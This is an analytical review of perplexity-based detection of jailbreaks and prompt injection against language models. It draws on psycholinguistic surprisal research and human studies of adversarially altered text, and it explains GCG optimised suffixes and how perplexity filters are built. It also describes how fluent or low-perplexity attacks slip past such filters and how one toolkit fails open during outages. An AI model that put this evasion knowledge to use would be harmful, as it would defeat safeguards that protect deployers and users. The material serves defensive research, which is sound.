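# Can unusual input text reveal adversarial intent towards a language model?

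## What counts as odd text and what counts as an attack

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Chatbots and software agents run on such models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests. People who want the refused help, or who want to hijack a model while it works for somebody else, attack it through its input. Some of these inputs are jumbles of word fragments, punctuation and code that don't look like anything a person would type. Because a language model can also score how improbable a text is, a simple defence is to score every input and treat the very improbable ones as likely attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists filters of this kind among the defences for models already in use.

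A filter that flags improbable text assumes that the sender probably means harm. It can therefore flag harmless users, who write plenty of improbable text, and miss attackers who write ordinary prose. Measuring how often it makes these errors requires a score for improbability, which is easy to get, and a rule for deciding which inputs count as attacks, which is harder. Studies differ on this rule more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

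### From probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are character sequences common enough to have an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one or a bracket. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of a tokeniser (the routine that cuts text into tokens) that splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability". At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. A system writes text by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it and repeating. It scores text that somebody else wrote by looking up the probability of each token that actually came next.

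The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$s(t_n) = -\log_2 p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A detector that scores tokens can use these values directly, but psycholinguists, who use surprisal to model how people read, have to convert from tokens to words. Pimentel and Meister found that many linguistic studies had computed word probabilities wrongly with the GPT family's tokenisers, which mark where a word begins but not where it ends.

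Entropy describes the position before the token arrives. It is the average surprisal over everything that could come next, with each candidate token $u$ weighted by its probability:

$$H_n = -\sum_{u} p(u \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}) \log_2 p(u \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

*Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), a study of reading, defines entropy as the expected value of surprisal. Four candidate tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give an entropy of 1.75 bits, while 1,024 equally likely candidates give 10 bits. A token with a surprisal of 10 bits is therefore unremarkable in the middle of a random password, where every continuation is about that improbable, but unusual at a position with an entropy near 2 bits.

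Perplexity turns the surprisals of a text of $N$ tokens into one score:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(t_n)}$$

Some papers use natural logarithms and replace 2 with *e*, which gives the same result. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) interprets perplexity as roughly the weighted number of options that remain open at each token. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) credits surprisal and entropy to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, and perplexity to Jelinek and colleagues in 1977.

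A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has surprisals of 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The mean is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Adding a fifth token with probability 1/1024, which has a surprisal of 10 bits, raises the total from 6 bits to 16, the mean to 3.2 bits and the perplexity to 2^3.2, or about 9.2. Because perplexity depends on the mean surprisal, the same token has less effect in a longer text. After a hundred tokens that average 1.5 bits, it raises the perplexity only from 2.8 to 3.0.

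### Odd compared with what?

An input is odd only relative to a reference distribution, which is a body of text or a model trained on it. The input's probability depends on the model used to calculate it, and that model's probabilities depend on the text it learned from.

Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024), in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, scored samples of Finnish, English and program code with several models. The same lines of code had a mean perplexity per character of 27.3 under FinGPT 13B, a Finnish model, and 3.15 under StarCoder, a code model. A perplexity of 27.3 means that each character was about as hard to predict as a random draw from 27 equally likely characters. The order reversed for Finnish sentences, which had a mean of 1.92 under FinGPT and 3.83 under StarCoder.

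Luukkonen and colleagues calculated perplexity per character because perplexity per token depends on how the tokeniser cuts the text, so models with different tokenisers produce numbers on different scales. A larger vocabulary alone raises the figure, as *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* points out. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), which measures the perplexity of code under 18 models, avoids the problem by ranking programming languages within each model instead of comparing raw values. A rule like "flag everything above a perplexity of 500" is therefore meaningless unless it names the scoring model.

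Measuring how odd a text is also requires choosing what to compare it with. A page of code is unusual compared with general English prose but ordinary in the daily traffic of a coding assistant. Even a single model's training data contains more than one possible reference. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreaks that exploit this by using input outside the range of text that the model's safety training covered, but inside the range that the rest of its training taught it to handle. Such input may be fairly ordinary compared with the rest of the training data, in which case a score based on that data will miss it.

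Perplexity is only one measure of how much an input differs from the reference distribution. Distributional oddness is the broader term for any such measure, including those that researchers take from a model's internal representation of the input.

### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the person who sends it.

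In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in third-party text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The user may be the victim. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use the term more broadly, for any case in which a system treats attacker-controlled content as instructions, and call the planted kind "indirect". *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack benchmarks, defines prompt injection by the outside source of the instructions. This narrower sense is more useful for detection, because a filter that checks only the user's message will miss a planted instruction, however odd it is.

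An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to overcome a refusal. A search that optimises only for the model's compliance does not select for readable text. The resulting suffixes are often nonsensical and high in perplexity, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*.

A natural-language attack is fluent prose that works through its meaning or framing. It is implicit if it never states its harmful aim. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction between "token-level" and "prompt-level" attacks, and notes that people or other language models may write the prompt-level kind.

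The four terms can overlap. "Jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe what the text is for and how it arrives, while "optimised suffix" and "natural-language attack" describe what it is made of. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* notes that the output of one search method can serve as a jailbreak or an injection. Perplexity relates only to what the text is made of.

### What "adversarial" means

Studies of detection sort their test inputs into adversarial and harmless. "Adversarial" may refer to the sender's purpose, the harmfulness of the request, or the success of the attack. The three often coincide, which is probably why the difference gets so little attention.

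Adversarial intent here means the sender's purpose of making a model do what its developer or deployer forbids. This follows the everyday meaning of intent as purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise call an attack an intentional action by an adversary, and the NIST taxonomy defines a jailbreak by what the attacker intends.

Harmfulness depends on what is requested, regardless of who requests it, and people judge it differently. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a project that built a moderation tool and the data to train it, had three people label each test prompt as harmful or not. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the project counts as moderate.

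Success is a fact about the model's output. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, writes it out formally. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would refuse, and a transformation turns it into a jailbreak prompt $P_{\text{j}}$. The model answers $P_{\text{j}}$ with a response $R$, and the attack succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}$$

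which means that the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. The judge never receives $P_{\text{j}}$. According to *SoK*, the transformation may alter the surface of the prompt so much that it no longer serves for matching intent. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to read intent off the surface of the prompt.

A failed attempt counts as an attack under some of these meanings but not others. Suppose someone with a bad purpose disguises a harmful request and the model refuses it. The purpose and the request are still bad, but the judge returns "false", and a test set that keeps only successful attacks will omit the attempt. A good detector should still flag it. A system can also misbehave when there is no adversary, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count weaknesses that people trigger by accident as vulnerabilities.

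Safety testers are harder to classify. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, produces the same inputs as real attacks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning or any chance to appeal. Those researchers had adversarial intent in the narrow sense that they wanted the model to do something its developer forbids, but they meant no harm. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a framework under which organisations authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Such an authorisation makes a tester's input plainly not an attack, but it doesn't show in the text, which can be identical to what the tester sent before being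 authorised.

Ordinary requests raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, and who may want to repair the software or break into it. OpenAI responded by checking who the user is. The consequences also depend on the setting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same string may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

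Datasets also use "adversarial" to describe the form of a prompt. To build the WildGuard data, Rao and colleagues took plain requests, some harmful and some benign, and had a language model rewrite them using two to seven tactics mined from real conversations. They call every rewritten prompt "adversarial". Among the standalone prompts in the training set, 11,289 are adversarial and harmful and 11,411 are adversarial and benign. The benign ones are worded like jailbreaks, but they ask for nothing forbidden and don't come from an attacker. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, uses WildGuard's benign prompts, both plain and rewritten, to find models that refuse too readily.

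A perplexity score depends on the text, its context and the scoring model. Two people who send the same string in the same context therefore get the same score from the same model, even if their intentions differ. When a study reports that a detector caught some share of the "attacks", the figure applies to whatever property the study used to label text as an attack.

### Counting catches and false alarms

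A detector gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose that a developer runs one on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The opening inference, from a flag to the sender, depends on a different probability, that a flagged input is an attack. Here 80 of the 130 flagged inputs are attacks, or about 62%. That share would fall if attacks were rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

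Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982), a paper about reading medical scans, explains this area as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For an attack detector, it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. If two attacks score 900 and 40, and three harmless inputs score 30, 35 and 60, the attack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend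 to score as more ordinary than harmless text.

Very different detectors can have the same AUROC. A detector that scores half of the attacks above everything else and cannot tell the other half from harmless text has an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it can catch half of all attacks without a false alarm. A detector that raises every attack's score slightly can also reach 0.75 if the scores of attacks and harmless inputs both follow bell curves of equal width, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it would catch fewer than one attack in ten. For anyone who has to set a threshold, recall at a stated false-positive rate is more useful than AUROC.

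## How people read and judge unusual text

Human readers react to improbable words too, and psycholinguists have measured the reaction in reading times and brain waves. If odd text also made people suspect the writer, that would lend some support to a filter that infers intent from oddness. Researchers have mostly studied the two reactions separately. Some researchers time people reading ordinary prose, and others show people altered sentences and ask whether anything looks wrong.

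### Why an improbable word takes effort

Surprisal theory holds that the effort of understanding a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. John Hale proposed it in 2001, and *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) derived the same rule from an account of what a reader must do with each new word.

On Levy's account, a reader partway through a sentence has several interpretations in play and gives each a probability. An interpretation here is a complete sentence together with its structure or meaning. The next word eliminates every interpretation that doesn't contain it, and the reader redistributes the lost probability among the rest. Levy measures the size of this revision by relative entropy, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If $P_k(T)$ is the probability of interpretation $T$ after $k$ words, then

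$$\sum_T P_{k+1}(T)\log_2\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = -\log_2 p(w_{k+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_k)$$

The left side is the revision and the right side is the surprisal of the new word. They are equal because the probability of every remaining interpretation grows by the same factor. Suppose four interpretations have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the next word fits only the last two. The word then had a probability of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. Each remaining interpretation now has a probability of 1/2, four times what it had before, so the relative entropy is log₂ 4, which is also 2 bits.

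Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, describe reading as updating beliefs about what the sentence means. Those beliefs are not about the writer. Levy lets a word's probability depend on context outside the sentence, so knowing who is writing can change how surprising a word is. But a filter needs to work in the other direction, inferring the writer's intent from how surprising the text is.

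### Milliseconds per bit

A simpler theory is that readers guess the next word and save some time whenever they guess right. Smith and Levy (2013) point out in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* that average reading time would then fall linearly as the word's probability rises. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take practically the same time to read, since readers would almost never guess either. Under surprisal theory, the rarer word would take more effort because its surprisal is 3.3 bits higher. If the guessing theory were right, human reactions would barely change across the range of low probabilities where a filter for odd text has to work.

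In a cloze task, the traditional way to measure how predictable a word is, people read the start of a sentence and write how it continues. Over 90% of them continue "The children went outside to" with "play". The method is imprecise for words that fewer than 5 to 10% of people supply, so it can't show how reading time varies among unlikely words. Smith and Levy instead took probabilities from a statistical language model and compared them with two large sets of reading times. Reading time followed the logarithm of probability, from nearly certain words to one-in-a-million words. They estimated that it rose by 3.75 milliseconds per bit, or each time the probability halved. At that rate, a one-in-a-million word, at about 20 bits, takes about 75 milliseconds longer to read than a certain one.

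*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points, drawn from eye tracking and from tasks in which readers uncover or choose one word at a time. The researchers estimated word probabilities with five language models, from simple word-sequence counts to GPT-3. They fitted curves of different shapes to the reading times and scored each on held-out data. Raw probability did worst. Among the fixed curves, a straight line in surprisal did best overall, and a curve free to take any shape did not do significantly better. However, the margins between neighbouring shapes were small, and some combinations of dataset and language model favoured a steeper curve.

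The best evidence that reading time is linear in a word's raw probability came from a 2021 self-paced reading study by Brothers and Kuperberg, which used sentences written for the experiment. Shain and colleagues reanalysed its data with probabilities from GPT-2 and found that a logarithmic effect fitted better. In 2026 Buggy and colleagues repeated the study with eye tracking and also found a logarithmic effect. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the 2026 study as the only recorded replication and gives its outcome as "failed".

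Nearly all of this work was on English. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used eye-tracking records of people reading the same 12 encyclopaedia-style articles in their native languages, with 29 to 54 readers per language. The languages came from five families and included Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. The main measure was gaze duration, the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it. Surprisal, calculated with a multilingual model, improved the prediction of gaze duration in every language, even after accounting for word length and frequency. Each bit of surprisal added 2 to 4 milliseconds to gaze duration.

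Wilcox and colleagues also tested entropy, the surprisal a reader should expect before seeing the next word. Replacing surprisal with entropy made predictions of reading times worse, but using both improved them slightly over surprisal alone in data pooled across languages. Readers may therefore set aside some time in advance when the next word is hard to predict.

The slowdown is well established for ordinary prose. Participants in these studies read articles, stories and, in one dataset, a whole novel. None of them read anything like an optimised suffix, so extending the line to such text is a guess.

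### Where readers and models part ways

Surprisal doesn't fully explain reading difficulty, even in grammatical English. In a garden-path sentence, the opening words lead the reader to an interpretation that a later word rules out. The usual example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. Levy (2011) credits surprisal with considerable success in explaining why people stumble in such sentences. But in a large 2024 benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that language-model surprisal did not explain how much difficulty people had, and Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, notes that off-the-shelf models notoriously underestimate it. Having to reinterpret the sentence seems to add more difficulty than the improbability of the later word accounts for.

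A second mismatch appears as models get larger. Among small models, those that predict text better also predict reading times better, but past a certain size this relationship reverses. Shain and colleagues got a closer fit to reading times from the small version of GPT-2 than from GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest, Pythia-70m, fit best.

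Shain and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's training data may have included the test passages, which would make its surprisals too low. That may contribute, but Cotterell reports that Oh and colleagues found in 2025 that the reversal persists in models whose training data excluded the passages. The reversal may also occur because large models can predict rare names and stock phrases that most readers can't. So a developer who upgrades the scoring model in a filter should not assume that the new scores will better match what people find odd.

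People and language models differ more starkly in how they process text they have already seen. Gruteke Klein and colleagues analysed the eye movements of 360 native English speakers who each read ten Guardian articles and then reread two of them. On the second reading, people still slowed down at words that were improbable given the preceding text, although less than before. To match what the readers had seen, the researchers also gave the model the earlier copy of the paragraph. The model's surprisals then fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times. A language model can copy a page word for word from its context, whereas people remember the gist. A strange passage that appears twice in one input may therefore have low surprisal the second time, even though a person would still find it strange.

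Ordinary surprisal also ignores similarity of meaning. Suppose a reader gives "sofa" a probability of 7/16 and "couch" a probability of 1/16. "Couch" then has a surprisal of 4 bits, although it means what the reader expected. Meister and colleagues propose a version that counts similar words as partial matches:

$$h_z(w) = -\log_2 \sum_{w'} z(w,w')\,p(w'\mid \text{context})$$

Here $z$ runs from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for equivalent ones. If "sofa" and "couch" count as equivalent and nothing else resembles them, their probabilities add up to 1/2 and the surprisal of "couch" drops to 1 bit. When similarity was based on meaning, the adjusted score improved predictions of reading times beyond ordinary surprisal in two of four English datasets. This mixed evidence gives some reason to think that readers have less trouble with an unexpected synonym than a token-by-token score would suggest.

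### Is surprisal a theory?

Cotterell accepts that surprisal has often correlated with reading times and argues that surprisal theory, as researchers now practise it, is a tautology. The argument is short. Let $d(u\mid c)$ be the effort of reading unit $u$ in context $c$, and let it take any values at all. Now define a language model by

$$q(u\mid c)=\frac{e^{-d(u\mid c)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-d(u'\mid c)}}$$

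The surprisal of each unit under this model equals its effort plus a constant that depends only on the context. If three possible next words take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the model gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals, in natural logarithms, are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, each 0.59 less than the effort. Under mild mathematical conditions, some language model will fit any pattern of effort perfectly, so surprisal theory rules nothing out until somebody chooses the model on independent grounds.

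In practice, researchers assumed, mostly without saying so, that the right model is the one that best describes a large body of text. This made the theory testable, because that model should then also best predict reading times. The largest models predict them poorly, which counts against the assumption, and Cotterell concludes that it is false. He would replace it with limits on the model that psychologists can establish without using reading times. One candidate is a model whose memory of the context decays as human memory does.

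Cotterell considers the defence that every theory leaves something unspecified. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, is also untestable until somebody specifies the forces. He replies that physicists fixed their force laws in advance and used them to find Neptune. He likens recent psycholinguistics to the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers invented to explain anomalies in Mercury's orbit and never found. His example is a 2026 study by Yoshida and colleagues, who reproduced the garden-path slowdown by training a language model on garden-path reading times. The criticism is fair, but the retrained models still failed to reproduce some effects that psychologists attribute to memory, so in practice the theory is harder to fit to any given result than the proof suggests.

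Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They distinguish Surprisal Theory from surprisal, the number that researchers extract from whichever model is available, which is why the title has a lower-case "s". They examined how three models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, arrive at their predictions layer by layer. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, but the two models reached them differently. Pythia's early layers gave higher probability to fragments of punctuation and code, while GPT-2's gave higher probability to real words almost from the start. They argue that a researcher who treats the two models as equivalent is no longer making any claim about how people read.

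They compared the models' probabilities with the completions people had supplied for 3,085 sentences. The best correlation was 0.45, and the match was worse for improbable completions than for probable ones. Part of this difference may only reflect how few people supply any given rare word. Still, the agreement between people and models is least certain for the unusual text a filter is meant to catch.

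They also point out that Natural Stories, a popular collection of self-paced reading times, was released with its measurements shifted by one word. Its maintainers announced the mistake only in May 2025. By then over 120 papers had cited the collection, and many had reported that surprisal predicted effort at the current word, when the reading times actually belonged to an adjacent word. Shain and colleagues' 2024 study includes Natural Stories among its six datasets. Their overall result doesn't depend on it, but it was the one dataset that leaned towards a steeper curve, and that evidence now deserves less weight.

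Cotterell replies in a footnote that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' complaint about opaque models would count against any attempt to measure a theory this abstract, and that they never define what makes a model a "black box". Both critiques are compatible with the slowdown itself, but they undermine the idea that a language model's surprisal is a ready-made substitute for a human reaction.

### Noticing a mismatch and repairing it

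Brain recordings give a second measure of surprise. The N400 is a dip in voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported it in 1980, using sentences with absurd endings such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". The dip is smaller for words that fit their context. Kuperberg and Jaeger (2016) treat that early work as evidence that context makes predictable words easier to process. Frank and colleagues found that a word's surprisal predicts the size of its N400.

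Buxó-Lugo and colleagues warn against treating the N400 and reading time as measures of the same thing, since the two very probably come from different mechanisms. An N400 indicates that a word fits badly, which could happen with a joke, a slip or a deliberate attack.

After noticing a mismatch, a reader still has to decide what to make of it, and often decides that the writer meant something else. Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi set out a theory of this in 2013 under the name of noisy-channel inference. Writers make slips and readers misread, so the sentence a reader perceives may not be the one the writer intended. A sensible reader weighs how likely each possible intention was against how easily it could have turned into the words on the page:

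$$p(\text{intended}\mid\text{perceived}) \propto p(\text{intended})\,p(\text{perceived}\mid\text{intended})$$

Taken literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle received the daughter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers think a writer is 1,000 times more likely to mean that the daughter received the candle, and that writers leave out "to" one time in 100. The odds are then 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1, that the writer left out "to", so the reader mentally restores it and reads on.

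Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by asking people comprehension questions about implausible sentences. People were more likely to abandon the literal meaning when a single small change would repair the sentence, and more likely to assume that a word was missing than that one had been added. Their readings also depended on what they had learned to expect from the source. They repaired more sentences when the surrounding ones contained obvious errors, and took more sentences literally when many of the surrounding ones were implausible but well formed.

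This theory treats noise as accidental. To suspect foul play, a reader would also have to consider that somebody changed the words on purpose, and have some idea of how common that is and what the results look like. Repair also requires the text to be close to a sensible sentence. A missing "to" is easy to restore, but a run of brackets and word fragments has no obvious original. Readers can't explain such a string as a slip, so they may become suspicious, but we can't infer from this what they would suspect.

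### Does altered text look suspicious?

The closest evidence on readers' suspicion comes from an older kind of attack on classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. An attacker changes a few letters or words so that the classifier gives the wrong answer but people still understand the text the same way. The attack may fail if a reader notices the tampering, so researchers began to ask people whether they could spot it.

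Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, review two earlier studies. In one, Morris and colleagues showed people an even mix of real film reviews and versions altered by TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms. The judges correctly labelled sentences as real or computer-altered 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between sentences. Nine of ten judges thought one altered review was written by a human. Judges split five to five on an unaltered review that contained the words "tearjerker", "brogue" and "accentuating". Tonni and colleagues suspect that the unusual vocabulary caused the split.

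Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) ran a larger survey with nine word-swapping attacks and three datasets. People judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered. When told how many words had changed, people found 45.28% of those words.

Participants in both studies could only answer yes or no. To measure degrees of suspicion, Tonni and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Crowd workers rated 3,015 sentences, of which a fifth were original film reviews and the rest had been altered by one of four methods. No worker saw two versions of the same review.

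| Version of the review | Type of change | Mean rating | Share rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.05 | 17% |
| Alzantot | Synonyms | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi | Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | Words proposed by a language model | 2.68 | 35% |
| All altered versions | | 2.42 | 27% |

Every average rating falls on the human side of 3, the undecided point. Reviews altered by the two synonym methods were not reliably distinguishable from the originals, although the differences came close to the usual threshold for significance. A detector that flagged every review these raters scored 4 or 5 would have a recall of 27% and a false-positive rate of 17%. A rough AUROC calculated from the published counts is about 0.58, not much better than guessing.

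Tonni and colleagues call 27% "ridiculously low" and suggest instead counting every rating above 1 as some degree of suspicion. That raises the share of altered sentences counted as suspicious to 71%, closer to the 60% in the earlier survey. But it also raises the share for original reviews to 61%, compared with 21% in that survey. The gap between altered and original text is ten percentage points under either count, so the looser one doesn't show that raters were any better at telling them apart.

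The raters also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43 of them. The researchers separately recruited three native English speakers, who disagreed about as much, so carelessness among crowd workers probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

BAE drew the most suspicion in Tonni and colleagues' study, although it uses a language model to choose replacements that suit the context, which should favour fairly probable words. This is only a hint that suspicion doesn't simply follow surprisal, because Tonni and colleagues did not measure the surprisal of their sentences. The ranking also isn't stable across studies. Dyrmishi and colleagues found TextFooler's sentences more suspicious than BAE's, by 61.5% to 50.6%, and Tonni and colleagues can't explain the difference.

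Suspicion was only weakly related to how much a sentence differed from its original. Across eleven standard measures of overlap and similarity, the strongest correlation with the ratings was −0.14. This makes sense because the raters never saw the originals. They could judge only whether a sentence looked odd to them, and unaltered reviews can look odd too.

A further experiment supports that interpretation. Tonni and colleagues trained programs to predict the suspicion ratings, each using only one kind of sentence. The program trained on the original reviews did best on the whole test set, with a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for those trained on a single attack. Much of what makes people suspicious seems to be present in unaltered text.

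Raters' expectations also mattered. In a smaller survey, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions telling raters, truthfully, that altered sentences outnumbered real ones. The order of the methods stayed the same, and the researchers consider the effect minor. But the average suspicion score for original reviews rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same average that altered sentences had received in the main survey.

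Attackers can also try to reduce suspicion directly. Tonni and colleagues added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler and asked people to compare the results with its normal output. In 18 of 23 pairs, most judges thought the version with the limit looked more like human writing. The sample is tiny, and the researchers picked sentences that had looked especially bad to begin with. Still, the result suggests that attackers can learn to remove some of what people notice in such text.

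### From alteration to motive

The raters in all three studies judged whether a computer had altered a text, not whether its writer meant harm. Tonni and colleagues told their raters beforehand that some sentences had gone through an algorithm designed to fool another computer system, and asked them only to find the changes. Their scores therefore can't show whether strange wording would lead an unprompted reader to suspect an attack.

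Judging whether text has been altered is different from judging whether its writer is hostile. Someone may use a translation program or grammar checker to alter text without any hostile purpose, and a person can write a hostile message in flawless prose without a computer's help. A reader could therefore identify every altered text correctly and still know nothing about the writers' motives.

People sometimes take bad writing as a sign of bad intent. Tonni and colleagues mention the standard advice to watch for errors and clumsy text as signs of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal money or passwords. The advice is useful because the recipient also has other evidence, such as a sender who claims to be a bank and asks for a password. Clumsy wording makes that claim less believable, since a bank would presumably have checked its spelling. The same mistakes in a note from a neighbour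 would suggest only that the neighbour types badly.

None of the studies described here measured both surprisal and perceived malice. Participants in the reading-time studies weren't asked about the writer, and the suspicion studies didn't cover motive. In a direct test, researchers would calculate the surprisal of a set of texts, then ask one group of readers whether each text looks altered and another group whether its writer means harm. The existing evidence from human readers links improbable words to extra effort, and weakly links altered text to a suspicion that a computer was involved. Readers who blame the writer are probably relying on the request in the text and who seems to be making it.

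## Scoring a whole prompt by its perplexity

A perplexity filter computes one perplexity score for the whole prompt and compares it with a limit. It doesn't use the evidence a suspicious reader would, such as who sent the prompt or what they requested. Researchers took up the idea in 2023, after Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated search for optimised suffixes.

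### From prompt to verdict

The developer first chooses a scoring model. It can be different from the model that the filter protects, and a small one reduces the compute needed for the check. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still used for this purpose. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, which documents the jailbreak checks in the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, specifies the "large" version of GPT-2.

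The scoring model assigns a probability to each token of the prompt, and the software converts the average surprisal into a perplexity. Suppose a harmful request has 10 tokens with an average surprisal of 5 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2^5, or 32. An attacker then appends a 20-token suffix that averages 13 bits per token. The total is now 50 + 260 = 310 bits over 30 tokens, or about 10.3 bits per token, and the perplexity is about 1,290. A filter with a limit of 1,000 blocks the prompt with the suffix but passes the bare request. This is intended, because the protected model should refuse the bare request by itself, and the filter only has to catch the suffix that would overcome the refusal.

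Choosing the limit is the hard part. A developer who has examples of attacks can pick the value that best separates them from harmless prompts, but one without examples can only look at ordinary text and decide how much of it to block. *SoK*, which compares a perplexity filter with other checks on a model's input and output, used Llama-2-7b as the scoring model. It set the limit at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, a rule that lets a single oddly worded request determine the limit. With that limit, 62% of GCG attacks got through, as did every attack of eight other kinds. The filter also had the lowest false-positive rate in the comparison, as expected with such a high limit.

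The software then blocks the prompt or passes it on. NVIDIA measured an average delay of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. If the scoring server is down, NVIDIA's filter passes the prompt on and logs the failure, so an outage removes the protection without alerting the user or the calling program.

### High scores for attacks and for some harmless prompts

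*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) tested the method on a large scale, using GPT-2 to score the prompts. Prompts counted as attacks based on their purpose, whether or not they worked.

They ran the published GCG code against Vicuna-7b, an open chat model, for 67 harmful requests. The search produced 20 suffixes for each request, which made 1,407 machine-generated prompts when the starting strings were included. They also added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. The harmless prompts numbered about 175,000 and came from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, reasoning problems and searches for Python code.

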